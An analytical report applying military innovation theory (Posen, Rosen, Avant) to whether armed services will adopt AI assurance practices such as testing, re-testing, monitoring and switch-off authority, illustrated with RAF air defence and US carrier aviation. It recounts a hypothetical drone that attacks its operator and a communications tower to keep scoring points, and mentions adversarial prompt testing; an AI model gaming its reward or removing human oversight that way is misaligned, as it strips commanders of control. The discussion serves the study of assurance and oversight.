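# Military innovation theories and whether armed services will adopt AI assurance practices

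## What the question means and what would count as adoption

Military innovation theory is the branch of strategic studies concerned with why armies, navies and air forces change the way they fight, and why they so often do not. AI assurance is the work that gives justified confidence, before and during use, that an artificial intelligence (AI) system will do what its users intend. Armed forces are taking up AI quickly. The US Defense Department had counted 378 uses of it by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Whether armed forces will also take up assurance is a separate question. The answer depends at least as much on how military organisations change as on the technology, and scholars of military innovation disagree about how they change.

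### Services, ministries and doctrine

An armed service is an army, navy, air force, marine corps or space force, with its own officers, budget and promotion system. It answers to a defence ministry, such as Britain's Ministry of Defence or the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. Politicians run the ministry, and most of them leave within a few years. Officers who go on to command a fleet or a division stay in one service for twenty-five years or more, and that service's own officers decide whether to promote them at each step. In the United States, separate commands run military operations, using forces that the services have recruited, trained and equipped. Each service still largely decides what its officers learn, practise and get rewarded for.

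Much of what the captain learns is doctrine, the principles and procedures that a service writes down, teaches and expects its units to follow. Doctrine is "authoritative but requires judgment in application", according to the official American definition, which appears in the Navy Warfare Development Command's briefing *Doctrine* (2001). An officer needs a good reason to depart from it, but doing so is not disobeying an order. Lieutenant Commander Dudley Knox of the US Navy, in a 1915 account included in the same briefing, thought that doctrine should let the subordinate commanders of a large force act promptly and in harmony, as the commander-in-chief would wish, without asking him before every decision.

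Knox's point also applies to software. A lieutenant whose targeting program starts to behave oddly will do what she learned at school and on exercise rather than call the Pentagon. If neither covered the case, she will improvise.

Each American service writes its own doctrine. Army headquarters issued the U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019), its doctrine on doctrine itself. The Army's Training and Doctrine Command ran the large rewrite of manuals that began the same year, according to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC delivers new doctrine to equip unit leaders*. The U.S. Army's *Institutional to Operational* describes the tiers of manuals. Army doctrine publications hold the fundamental principles, field manuals add tactics and procedures, and techniques publications explain how to perform particular tasks. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, develops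 joint doctrine for services fighting together, a duty Congress wrote into law.

None of this guarantees that anyone acts on the manuals. The Army article on the tiers acknowledges that many soldiers know the publications exist but do not see their value for training. Britain has had a similar difficulty. The stated purpose of the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre's *Army doctrine primer (ADP)*, since withdrawn, was to help change the British Army's cultural attitude to doctrine, which suggests that the army was not already reading it. Before the Second World War, the same army had written doctrine for tanks and infantry to fight together, but the two arms were slow to do so.

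An order from the ministry must go through more steps than a manual does before units follow it. The service's headquarters must turn it into a regulation of its own. Someone must then find money, rewrite courses and free up training days, and a brigade commander must decide what to drop to make room. The US defence department's plan for Responsible AI, its term for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, shows how much can depend on the later steps. According to GAO, the 2022 plan has 64 lines of effort. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who works at ministry level, supplies guidance and policy. The services and defence agencies carry out the lines of effort assigned to them and identify the people and resources themselves. Under a 2023 strategy, they are to proceed according to levels of maturity that they assess themselves.

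Such an order can lapse without anyone acting in bad faith. The brigade commander receives dozens of them, and he will put first the ones where someone pays for the time, inspects the result or asks about it when he comes up for promotion.

### What assurance consists of

One example is a program that marks vehicles in drone video for an analyst. Maven, the US Defense Department's flagship AI project since 2017, does roughly this.

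Before any analyst relies on the program, testers should run it on footage it was not trained on and judge it against a pass mark they set in advance. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, asked companies for a system that could do this kind of testing on any AI from any vendor. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes a request that goes well beyond accuracy. Testers should be able to degrade the network to see whether the model still functions with little information, and attack the model with hostile prompts to see whether an enemy could hijack or confuse it. They should also compare a person working with the AI against the person alone and the AI alone. That comparison matters for the drone video because a program that finds nineteen in twenty vehicles can still make the analyst worse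 at her job if she stops looking for the ones it misses.

When the vendor ships a new version, somebody has to test again, because a test result applies only to the version tested. A retrained model may be better on average but worse on the one kind of truck that matters in a particular valley. The Defense Innovation Unit asked for continuous assessment of new models as they come out, and the load is likely to grow. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the department to change its procurement so that it can bring in the most advanced models rapidly and from several vendors. As new versions arrive faster, re-testing takes up a larger share of assurance work. Re-testing also requires good records, because testers need to know what changed. A department instruction on software, which MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted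 Software Development* summarises, requires teams to record which models and versions they used to generate or test code.

Assurance continues once the program is in use. Someone compares what it marked with what was actually there, watches for drift when snow falls or the enemy changes camouflage, and has the means and authority to switch the program off. Assurance requires both this monitoring and the power to act on it.

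Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the American government's name for the technical core of AI assurance. In the June 2026 memorandum, "assurance" is one of four pillars of policy. The pillar covers TEVV, but it also covers contract clauses or other means to make sure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly alter a system on which troops depend, which amounts to assurance of supply. A service could therefore report progress on assurance by adding second vendors and tightening contracts, without running a single test. The two kinds of assurance can also conflict. A supplier that finds a dangerous fault in its model might want to switch the model off, and the memorandum is meant to take that power away from it, so someone in the military should be able to switch it off instead.

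Assurance has to guard against two kinds of failure that call for different remedies. One is unreliability, which means that a system does not perform as required under given conditions. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, had been running without a restart for about a hundred hours. A rounding error in its timekeeping had grown to about a third of a second, enough to make the radar look for an incoming Scud missile in the wrong part of the sky. The battery did not fire, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. Corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. Patriot was an automated weapon and not AI in today's sense, but the fault is a clear example of unreliability because everyone agreed on what the system should do and it failed to do it after running for too long.

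Misalignment is a system competently pursuing aims that its developers or commanders did not intend. The best-known military example is a hypothetical drone described at a London conference in 2023 by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. The drone earned points for destroying missile sites, and it attacked its human operator because the operator sometimes refused permission to strike. When its trainers penalised that, it attacked the communications tower that carried the refusals. Hamilton later explained that this was a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied having run any such simulation. There is no publicly documented case of a fielded military system behaving this way. The story still illustrates misalignment because every part of the drone works properly, so more reliable parts would not solve the problem. The White House memorandum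 separately defines reliability (performing as required), steerability (shaping a system to pursue given objectives) and controllability (monitoring it and correcting it), so its terms can distinguish misalignment from malfunction.

### Is assurance a military innovation?

Military innovation studies is the field that examines how armed forces change. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, notes that people often credit its founding to Barry Posen, whose 1984 book compared British, French and German doctrine between the world wars. Most scholars in the field are political scientists or historians, and Griffin observes that nearly all the research comes from serving or former officers, defence think tanks and academics with close ties to military education or defence policy. They disagree over whether change comes from civilian leaders, from rivalries between and within services,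 or from a service's culture. They mostly study forces trying to fight better, in cases such as armoured warfare, missiles, and counter-insurgency in Iraq and Afghanistan. Applying their theories to AI assurance therefore extends them beyond the kind of change they have mostly been used to explain.

That depends on what an innovation is, and the field has had trouble agreeing. CNA (2020), a research organisation that grew out of the US Navy's operations analysis, found no consensus inside or outside the Pentagon. People could do very different things, it noted, and all claim to be innovating. Two political scientists, Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck, went through dozens of earlier studies and in 2022 proposed a definition, which The World's *Unmaking modern strategy* (2022) quotes. A military innovation consists of "changes in the conduct of warfare", and specifically changes "designed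 to increase the ability of a military community to generate power". The important word is "designed". A change that its authors meant to add power counts even if it fails in battle. (Horowitz left for the Pentagon within weeks, to direct a new office for policy on emerging capabilities.)

Horowitz and Pindyck also treat innovation as a process with three stages: invention, incubation and implementation. Their example is the aircraft carrier, which the Royal Navy invented with HMS *Furious* in 1917. Incubation took place between the wars, when experiments at sea, war games and lobbying by naval aviators led the US Navy to see the carrier as a mobile airfield rather than a spotter for battleships. Implementation came in the Second World War, when the American and Japanese navies got far more out of carriers than the Royal Navy did.

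Assurance partly fits the definition, because watching a targeting program and switching it off when it drifts changes how a unit conducts war, if modestly. Its purpose fits less well. Testers usually test a model to avoid hitting the wrong thing rather than to hit the enemy harder, and the immediate result of their work is often delay or a refusal. On this reading, assurance is a constraint on an innovation.

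The US Department of Defense has taken the opposite view since 2022. According to GAO, its Responsible AI plan rests on the claim that trust overcomes hesitancy and so speeds adoption. This claim has some merit, because operators won't use a program they distrust, and an unused program adds no military power. If testing persuades them to use it, then testing is part of the innovation and belongs in the incubation stage, like the war games for the aircraft carrier.

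But the argument covers only the systems that pass. When a system fails its test and the service wants it anyway, trust and speed conflict, and the department's AI strategy of January 2026 gives priority to speed. The comparison with the war games is also loose, because those exercises explored what the ship could do, whereas assurance involves looking for the conditions under which a system fails and settling who may stop it. An ambitious officer's reason for running assurance trials is much less obvious than the reason for running war games.

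Assurance meets a looser definition more easily. CNA's own definition requires a significant change in an organisation and its practice, "potentially resulting in greater military effectiveness", and fewer deaths from friendly fire would surely qualify. Griffin also cites work by Kjell Inge Bjerga and Torunn Laugen Haaland on Norway, where new joint doctrine had little to do with fighting better but still served strategic purposes. However, one can always widen a definition to fit a case, and doing so does not extend the theories to cover it.

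Assurance is best treated as two things. Testing that helps a service field a system it can trust is part of an innovation in Horowitz and Pindyck's sense. The standing power to refuse a system or switch it off is a constraint, even if it leaves the force stronger over a whole war.

This matters because some theories hold that officers are persuaded to change by a new way of winning. They rally to a vision of the next war and build careers on it. Assurance, as a constraint, offers no such vision. If those theories are right, the parts of assurance that involve refusing systems or switching them off will spread only as part of some other change, and a service could become very good at AI warfare while adopting no more assurance than it needs to get its programs running. Theories based on outside pressure or culture don't require assurance to help win wars, so they apply to it better. The history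 of safety rules may therefore be a better guide here than the history of weapons.

### Five levels of adoption

"The Army has adopted AI assurance" could mean anything from a speech supporting it to routine practice across the service. This report sorts the evidence using the scale below, which was created for this report and has not been validated.

1. A leader's statement. A president, minister or service chief declares that AI must be trustworthy. The US defence secretary's memorandum of February 2020, which adopted ethical principles for AI, belongs here.
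2. A binding instruction. Named people acquire duties from a given date. Since 8 September 2026, under the software instruction that MeriTalk describes, a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function.
3. Money and staff. The service pays for testers, test ranges and computing, and gives particular people the job.
4. Written doctrine and training. Manuals tell a unit how to check which version it is running, what that version has passed and who may switch it off. Schools teach this, and exercises include a model that goes wrong.
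5. Careers, together with routine refusal. Officers who do the work well reach senior rank, and the service regularly declines to field what has not passed, with no scandal to prompt it.

A ministry can reach the second level by itself. Forecasting becomes difficult at the third level, because from there on the service has to give up money, training days or places on a promotion list. In October 2026, four years after the plan, GAO was still recommending that the CDAO address gaps in the Responsible AI workforce.

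The scale applies to one practice in one service, so a navy might be at the fourth level for testing before fielding and at the first for re-testing after updates. The levels do not have to be reached in order, since a unit in the field may start checking its software long before any manual requires it. Such improvisation is welcome, but it does not count as adoption by the service and can even hinder it. Griffin reports Sergio Catignani's finding, from the British Army in Afghanistan, that excellent adaptation at the army's lower levels may reduce the pressure on the institution to learn.

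The fifth level is the easiest to fake. A service that has never refused a system either has excellent suppliers or has a test that doesn't keep bad systems out, and outsiders can't tell which. The number of waivers also matters, because a service that grants them to most of the systems that fail is operating at the second level, even if its paperwork meets the fifth.

The U.S. Army's pre-jump inspection of paratroopers is a routine practice at the fifth and highest level of the scale, although no battle has been won because of it. Before paratroopers board an aircraft, a jumpmaster checks each one's helmet, harness and static line by hand, in a fixed sequence. The Army orders the inspection, pays for the people who carry it out, prints the sequence in a manual and runs a school that fails students who miss a serious fault in a timed test. Airborne units expect their junior leaders to qualify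 as jumpmasters, and a soldier normally needs the qualification to earn the senior parachutist's badge. If the jumpmaster finds a misrouted strap, the soldier does not jump until someone fixes it, regardless of his rank or how late the aircraft is.

Jumpmaster inspection has advantages that AI assurance lacks. Anyone who knows where to look can see a misrouted strap, and the jumpmaster usually jumps from the same door as the soldiers being inspected. The person who tests a targeting model may be a thousand miles from the people harmed by a flaw she missed.

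## Civilian intervention: Posen's model and how to check for it

If a service has little reason of its own to adopt assurance, someone outside it may have to supply one. Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) is the best-known account of how outsiders do this. It compares interwar British, French and German doctrine by whether each was offensive, defensive or deterrent, how well it fitted the government's political aims, and how innovative it was. Posen explains the results with organisation theory, which deals with how large bodies of people behave, and balance-of-power theory, which deals with how states respond to each other's strength. He finds both useful, balance-of-power theory somewhat more so.

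### Why services resist and politicians step in

A large organisation gets thousands of people to do a job reliably by dividing it into routines, training newcomers in them and promoting those who master them. Surprises disrupt these routines, so managers try to avoid surprises. They defend their budget to keep funding steady from year to year, and their autonomy to stop outsiders from rearranging the work halfway through.

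An armed service has more reason than most organisations to behave like this. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*, most services go for years without a reliable test of their equipment, organisation or tactics. An officer who wants to change the doctrine therefore can't prove that his version is better. His colleagues also know that they may have to go from garrison life to combat at short notice, when a mediocre doctrine that everybody has learned may be more useful than a good one that only half of them know. Self-interest reinforces this behaviour. A surgeon who quarrels with her hospital can move to another, but an infantry colonel has only one possible employer, so he has good reason to keep the service large and rich and to settle its disputes where outsiders can't see them.

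Posen concluded that services left to themselves would seldom innovate and would favour offensive doctrines, because attacking lets them follow their own plan instead of reacting to the enemy's. Organisations sometimes change after failing badly, when they see a chance to grow, or when outsiders press them. Services have few chances to fail publicly in peacetime, so Posen considered outside pressure the most important of the three.

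Posen uses balance-of-power theory to explain when civilians intervene. In that theory, no world government protects states from one another, so a state that sees a rival growing stronger will arm itself or look for allies. Posen argues that in quiet years politicians focus on winning elections and leave doctrine to the officers. When a rival frightens them, they examine the service's plans and order different ones if those plans don't match the danger.

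Politicians who intervene need the help of a maverick, an officer at odds with his service who knows the technical work. A prime minister can see that bombers could reach London, but he can't design the system that would stop them, and his official advisers will mostly offer what the service already wanted to do. As Small Wars Journal's *The Innovation Imperative* (2025) summarises the argument, policymakers lack the knowledge to develop new doctrine themselves. The maverick provides that knowledge, and in return the politicians give him money and protection.

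### British air defence, 1933 to 1940

Posen's main example of successful intervention is the defence of Britain against bombers. The Royal Air Force (RAF) held that the best defence was to bomb the enemy harder. According to *‘Despised and Neglected’?*, Alexander's history of British fighter defence, Sir Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF through the 1920s, compared air war to a football match, which no side could win by only defending its goal.

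In October 1933 Germany left the League of Nations. A month later the Cabinet appointed the Defence Requirements Committee, a group of service chiefs and senior officials, to advise on the worst gaps in Britain's defences. In February 1934 the committee named Germany as the ultimate potential enemy and proposed spending about £71 million over five years, roughly half of it on the army. Sir Edward Ellington, the chief of the air staff, did not want more fighters. The existing plan provided for 52 squadrons, 17 of them fighters, and he wrote that he would not agree to strengthen the defence at the expense of the offence until all 52 existed.

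Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor of the exchequer, persuaded the Cabinet to overrule both the committee and the Air Ministry. Ministers cut the committee's capital programme by about a third and the army's share by about half, according to *Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of the official history, and relied on a larger air force instead. Scheme A, adopted in July 1934, raised the planned first line of fighters by 65 per cent, from 204 to 336, and of bombers by 27 per cent, from 394 to 500.

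Ministers also ordered a review to turn the air defences from France towards Germany. Air Marshal Sir Robert Brooke-Popham led it, and in January 1935 he recommended a continuous defended zone from Portsmouth, around London and up to the Tees. The RAF still had no good way of knowing when a raid was coming. Bombers flew twice as fast as in 1918, so fighters had to take off while the raiders were still miles out to sea. The RAF's huge concrete mirrors, built to catch the sound of engines, gave too little warning. A committee of scientists under the chemist Henry Tizard first met on 28 January 1935. On 21 February it considered a paper by Robert Watson-Watt on detecting aircraft by radio, and five days later a demonstration near Daventry showed that the idea worked. The RAF formed Fighter Command in 1936 under Sir Hugh Dowding, who combined radar, ground observers, operations rooms and fighters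 into one system.

The other large intervention came in 1937, when Chamberlain's government asked Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for the co-ordination of defence, to review the cost of rearmament. Peden's *Problems of Setting Strategic Priorities* describes how Inskip, who had no department of his own, worked with a panel of senior civil servants. His memorandum of 15 December, *Defence Expenditure in Future Years*, put protection of the United Kingdom from air attack and of its trade routes first, and help for European allies last. The Cabinet accepted it, which meant the RAF would get fighters first and heavy bombers later. After the Munich crisis of September 1938, the government decided to expand Fighter Command to fifty squadrons. Fighter Command held off the Luftwaffe in the summer of 1940.

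This case follows Posen's sequence. A rival grows, ministers become alarmed and overrule the service, and an unusual officer builds what they want. But the ministers were also short of money, which isn't part of the theory. Chamberlain turned to fighters partly because Britain could no longer afford to match Germany bomber for bomber. The Cabinet acted out of fear, but the limited budget does much to explain what it chose.

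### What the air force had already done

According to Alexander's account of his book, Posen held that almost nothing useful had been done before 1934, which is hard to defend. In 1922 Air Commodore Steel and Colonel Bartholomew worked out how deep a belt of searchlights and fighters London needed, based on how long a fighter took to climb. When Trenchard proposed only 13 fighter squadrons the next year, his senior subordinates persuaded him to raise the number to 17. The air force then tested the system in exercises, and in 1931 its fighters intercepted 83 per cent of daylight raids and 46 per cent of night raids on London. Even the turn to science began partly inside the service, since Tizard visited Brooke-Popham's headquarters to discuss "electrical" means of early warning three months before Tizard's committee first met.

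Stephen Rosen, whose own theory attributes innovation to senior officers, argued in 1988 that the RAF's leaders had supported the gradual development of air defence since 1923. The historian John Ferris went further and called the Battle of Britain a walk-over. Jordan, in *Invented and Predicted Futures*, judges that by 1936 Britain probably had the best air defence system in the world. *RAF High Command in the Second World War* treats the mid-1930s reviews as the air force's own preparation for war, not just an administrative response to Germany.

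These historians have the stronger argument about what the RAF knew, but they may overrate how ready it was. Alexander is an RAF group captain writing in the RAF's own journal. Biplane bombers on a summer exercise were also much easier to intercept than the aircraft Germany was about to build. According to the official history, even the completed 52-squadron scheme would not have made the country safe.

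Posen also has a good reply, which is that civilian intervention prompted the RAF's work in the 1920s. In January 1920 the RAF disbanded the last squadron assigned to the country's air defence, and by 1922 the home defence force had only recovered to 24 aircraft. Ministers then became alarmed by the French air force, which had some 600 aircraft within reach of London. Lloyd George's government ordered a home force of 23 squadrons in August 1922, and the Cabinet raised this to 52 in June 1923, the same year from which Rosen dates the service's support. Steel and Bartholomew were therefore designing the defence for a force that politicians had just ordered. The first integrated defence of London, in 1917, also followed an order from the War Cabinet, after German bombers had killed 162 people in a single raid.

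The division of labour between politicians and officers seems fairly clear. Politicians decided, in 1917, 1922–23, 1934 and 1937, that Britain would have an air defence and roughly how large it would be. Ellington would have chosen a smaller fighter force. Officers worked out how to provide that defence, and they could move quickly in 1934 because the RAF had kept people who understood the problem. Posen's model leaves out this need for existing expertise, which matters a good deal for a new field like AI, where a service might have nobody who understands the problem.

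The politicians' fear influenced budgets even though it was exaggerated. British estimates often overstated German air strength, and according to the official history, the expected "knock-out blow" was based more on speculation than on evidence of German plans. In May 1938 one MP spoke of "very deep and very widespread anxiety" about air defence (Hansard, 1938).

### How much do mavericks achieve?

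Dowding looks like a clear example of a maverick. The military historian Allan Mallinson calls him one of the few senior RAF officers unconvinced by the bomber doctrine, and thinks he got the job of creating Fighter Command almost by default. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World's First Integrated Air Defense System* treats him and Tizard as the two pivotal figures.

He was an unusual outsider, though, because he had held one of the Air Ministry's top posts, in charge of supply and research, since 1930. Much of what he used also predated his command. Work on the radio system that tracked friendly fighters began in 1928, and a station commander at Biggin Hill, Wing Commander Grenfell, found the method of steering fighters "by eye" that controllers still use. Officers who advocated fighters were not persecuted either. Steel, who in 1923 had argued for more fighters than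 any other air marshal did, later ran Bomber Command.

Rosen's doubt about mavericks is more general. An officer who takes his case to politicians looks disloyal to his colleagues, who stop listening to him, so he can't change the service. Billy Mitchell, the American champion of air power, attacked his superiors in the newspapers. An army court martial convicted him in 1925 and he resigned soon afterwards.

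Admiral Hyman Rickover is the best counterexample. The US Navy twice passed him over for promotion to rear admiral, which would have forced him to retire. In 1953 senators held up the Navy's promotion list until it reconsidered, and Rickover then ran its nuclear propulsion programme until 1982. His patrons kept him in an office with money, staff and the power to choose his own people for long enough to train a generation of officers. A maverick without such an office probably achieves little beyond publicity. The Tizard committee suggests that civilian experts can do part of the maverick's job if a few officers will work with them.

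### Two masters who disagree

Posen writes of "civilians" as if they usually wanted the same thing. Deborah Avant, whom Griffin lists among the scholars building on Posen's work, addressed this weakness in *Political Institutions and Military Change* (1994). In Britain, the prime minister and the parliamentary majority normally keep or lose power together, so officers answer to a single civilian authority. They learn what it wants and expect to advance by providing it. American voters elect the president and Congress separately, and both have power over a service through money, law and the approval of senior promotions. An American service should respond much as a British one does when the president and Congress agree, but when they disagree, its officers can follow whichever one's wishes are closer to their own.

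Avant compared the British Army in Malaya, which adapted to fighting guerrillas after 1948, with the US Army in Vietnam, which largely did not. President Kennedy pressed the US Army from 1961 to take counter-insurgency seriously, but General George Decker, its chief of staff, told him that any good soldier could handle guerrillas. Congress was not pressing for the same change, and the Army went on rewarding officers for preparing to fight a large conventional war. The two wars differed in so many other ways that the comparison can't establish why the British adapted more. For example, the guerrillas in Malaya were a few thousand men with little outside help, while North Vietnam had a regular army.

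*Civilian Control of the Military* similarly concludes that, in the United States generally, an assertive legislature is a proper check on the president but tends to weaken civilian control of the military. This may be too pessimistic, because reformers can appeal to either the president or Congress. Congress saved Rickover, and in 1983 it created an independent weapons tester, DOT&E, against the Pentagon's wishes. Britain's single civilian master can also be less united than it looks. In the 1930s, each service had its own minister in the Cabinet, who bargained for it with the Treasury.

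### What follows for AI assurance

By Posen's reasoning, a service won't adopt much assurance on its own. Independent testers reduce its autonomy, testing takes money from things it wants more, and a bad result may upset plans that took years to agree on. The push has to come from politicians who fear AI failure more than delay.

That condition is hard to meet for AI assurance. In 1934, a minister who feared German bombers wanted British fighters to stop them. A minister who fears a rival's AI is likely to want more AI of his own, quickly, and to see testing as a delay. The balance of power therefore creates pressure against assurance, or at least against any part of it that takes time. That pressure would reverse only if politicians came to think that their own systems could lose a battle, kill their own troops or start a war by mistake. An accident might persuade them, as might proof that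 an enemy had hijacked a model. Even a false alarm might, since much of the panic of the 1930s rested on bad estimates.

Even frightened politicians would need time to change a service. Chamberlain, who was determined to act, was chancellor or prime minister from 1931 until May 1940, from before Ellington's refusal until shortly before the Battle of Britain. American defence secretaries seldom last four years, which is long enough to issue a binding instruction and perhaps provide some money, but probably not to establish new manuals, training and careers. Avant's problem of divided civilian control could also weaken the instruction in the United States. If the White House asks for speed and Congress asks for testing, a service that prefers speed can justify choosing it.

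Organisation theory can also be read as predicting that services will want assurance without civilian pressure. If they hate uncertainty, that alone should make them want assurance for a targeting program whose behaviour may change with every update. A brigade commander, for example, would not want to discover in the first hour of a war that the software has stopped recognising trucks.

The argument is partly right, because services do adopt checks that make their own equipment more predictable and that their own people control, as the Army did with the jumpmaster's inspection. But testing is only one way to get rid of uncertainty. A service can also refuse the system, confine it to trivial jobs, or avoid finding out how well it works. Its choice probably depends on how much a bad result would harm it.

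Between the wars, the RAF measured its fighter defences every few years and readily shared the interception rates internally. It showed far less interest in whether its bombers could find their targets, although its claim to independence rested on bombing. Some officers saw how limited the bomber force was, including Sir Edgar Ludlow-Hewitt, who ran Bomber Command from 1937. The decisive check came only in August 1941, after Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, asked for a study. David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant, examined hundreds of photographs taken by bombers over Germany and France. He found that only about one in three of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it.

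By analogy, a service might willingly test the AI that schedules its truck repairs but be much less willing to test the AI that its plan for the next war depends on. Dislike of uncertainty therefore leads a service to do some assurance, but the least on the systems where it has the most to lose from a bad test result.

### Checking for the mechanism

If Posen's model explains a change, the records should show certain events in order. Politicians should have put their worries in writing before the service changed course. The service should have objected, as Ellington did, because if it had already drafted the order itself, the politicians did not intervene. Money or posts should then have moved against the service's stated wishes. The politicians should also have protected an officer, or a group of civilian experts, who filled in the detail. For AI assurance, the strongest single document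 would be a minister's decision to delay a system because it had not passed its tests, despite a written protest from the service that wanted to field it.

Evidence that the service was already paying for testers before anybody told it to, or that its own officers asked the ministry for the rule, should count against the model. If the practice spread through several units while politicians ignored it, something other than civilian intervention caused it to spread. Posen's model would be in more trouble if alarmed politicians agreed with one another, stayed in office, backed a capable officer and still changed nothing, because intervention would then have failed even with all the theory's conditions met.

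The most common mistake is to count a civilian order as a successful intervention. US leaders have issued orders on autonomous weapons and AI since 2012, but the orders alone are not evidence that the services changed what they do. The decision from the Inskip review worked in one service and largely failed in another. Inskip ranked air defence, including the army's anti-aircraft units, highest and a continental war lowest. The War Office brought its programme within his spending limits, so a check of the total alone would have shown full compliance. But, as Peden shows, it met the limits by cutting the anti-aircraft units more heavily than the expeditionary force, and it gave the first three regular divisions enough ammunition to fight defensively in Europe. In March 1938 a Treasury official complained that the War Office was still "clinging to an army capable of fighting in the Continental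 role".

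## New careers inside a service: Rosen's model and how to check for it

The War Office could keep preparing to fight on the continent because the Cabinet controlled its money but not its officers' careers. The men who would command British divisions ten years later were rising under generals who wanted an army for France. Stephen Rosen bases his theory on this power over promotions. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), he argues that civilians can protect or speed up a change but can rarely create a lasting one in peacetime, because they do not choose the next generation of commanders.

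Rosen defines innovation as a change in how one of a service's main combat branches fights, or the creation of a new branch. He calls it reform when a service merely gets better at a job it already accepts.

### From an idea to a generation of officers

In Rosen's account, peacetime innovation begins when respected senior officers notice a change in the security environment, meaning the geography, politics and technology that neither they nor the enemy control. After 1898, for example, the United States had to defend the Philippines from across an ocean. The officers do not need to know much about a particular enemy. Between the wars, the United States had little intelligence on the Japanese navy, and war games did more to shape the US Navy's ideas.

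These officers then develop a theory of victory, an account of what the next war will be like and how to win it. It remains only an idea until they turn it into critical tasks, the daily work by which a service judges its officers. If the theory is that carriers will win the war, officers have to practise launching thirty aircraft quickly from a deck, and their captains have to judge them on how well they do it.

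Finally, the senior officers create a promotion pathway so that the young officers who do this work can reach high rank. A lieutenant who moves from battleships to aircraft is risking his career on a promise that his seniors will have to keep fifteen years later. He will believe that promise from an admiral with influence over promotions, but has less reason to believe it from a politician or a maverick whom the admirals dislike.

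The pace then depends on how fast one generation of officers replaces another. A service promotes nearly all its colonels from its own lieutenants, whereas a company that needs a head of software can hire one from outside next month. In the United States, a 1980 law governs the timing of promotions. A researcher quoted in *How Generals and Admirals Get Promoted Now and How That May Change* (Nieberg, 2024) describes it as a twenty-year "up-or-out" system, in which officers win promotion at set intervals or leave. The new way of fighting takes over when the officers who grew up with it sit on the promotion boards and those who grew up with the old one have retired.

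### How naval aviators got their ships

Carrier aviation is Rosen's best case. In August 1919 the US Navy downgraded its aviation division to a section of another office, and the navy secretary and the chief of naval operations both opposed giving aviation a bureau of its own. Then Brigadier General Billy Mitchell of the Army began campaigning for an independent air force that would have taken the Navy's aircraft. According to *Bureau of Aeronautics*, a chapter of the Navy's administrative history, this threat made the admirals set aside their differences. Congress created the bureau in July 1921.

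Its first chief was William Moffett, who had just commanded the battleship *Mississippi*. Naval History and Heritage Command's *March 7, 1921* describes how aviators had practised flying from a wooden deck built over one of the ship's gun turrets. Moffett therefore supported aviation, and battleship officers regarded him as one of their own. He ran the bureau for twelve years, until he died in the crash of the airship *Akron* in 1933. He also presented aviation as part of the existing navy, writing in 1925 that "the fleet and naval aviation are one and inseparable" (quoted by the California State Military Museum).

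The tactics came largely from the Naval War College at Newport, Rhode Island. The Navy had only one carrier, the small, experimental *Langley*, converted from a coal ship in 1922, so officers simulated most of their early carrier battles on the floor of a game room. In *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, van Tol (1997) recounts that the games suggested carriers strike in pulses, the side with more aircraft in the air has the advantage, and the first target should be the enemy's carrier. In 1925 Moffett sent Captain Joseph Reeves, the head of the college's tactics department, to test these ideas at sea. According to the blog Naval Gazing (2025), Reeves began by telling his pilots that they had no coordinated tactics and did not understand what their aircraft could do.

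Reeves wanted more aircraft in the air, but the *Langley*'s deck limited the number. A landing aircraft that missed the arresting wires would hit any parked forward, so the crew had to lower each aircraft into the hangar before the next could land. A barricade across the deck solved this. In June 1926 the bureau reported that the barricade had stopped landing aircraft from hitting parked ones, according to HistoryCentral's *United States Naval Aviation 1910-1995*. The Navy took to this safety device because it increased the ship's fighting power.

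In 1925 a House committee found that the Navy's system of promotion and pay still denied flyers the chance of high command and was lowering their morale, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Report Lampert Aircraft Committee* (1926) records. That November a board appointed by President Coolidge and chaired by the banker Dwight Morrow recommended reserving command of carriers, seaplane tenders and aviation schools for naval aviators, expressly to give them a career. Congress made this law on 24 June 1926. The U.S. Code's *Title 10* still requires the captain of an aircraft carrier to be a naval aviator or a naval flight officer.

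Hardly any pilots were senior enough to command a large ship, so Congress also let "naval aviation observers" command carriers. The Navy ran a course that taught senior officers about flying without qualifying them as pilots. Reeves had taken it in 1925. Others learned to fly in middle age. Ernest King got his wings at 48 and later commanded the *Lexington*, and William Halsey got his at 52 and took over the *Saratoga*. Younger aviators resented these latecomers, but the law had given ambitious officers outside aviation a reason to move into it.

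Officers who had flown since their youth waited a long time for the Navy's top jobs. When Moffett died, Time reported that the list of candidates to succeed him contained no flyers. President Roosevelt ignored the list and chose King. John Towers, who had learned to fly in 1911, became chief of the bureau in 1939. According to Time's *Navy Battle Lost*, about a dozen flyers had the age and experience for the Navy's top jobs, but only Towers had got one. After Congress created a five-star rank in December 1944, Time's *Clipped Wings* reported that the Navy's list for the next top promotions included no aviators. The first career flyer to head the Navy was Forrest Sherman, who earned his wings in 1922 and became chief of naval operations in 1949.

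By then the United States had won the Pacific war with carriers. Van Tol dates the mature idea of carriers as an independent striking force to 1944, eighteen years after the law. The aviators of the 1920s had enough rank to command squadrons, air groups and ships, even where older officers commanded the fleets. Raymond Spruance, who led one of the two American carrier task forces at Midway in 1942, had never been a pilot. A promotion pathway can therefore produce results before its first entrants reach the top, provided that senior officers listen to them.

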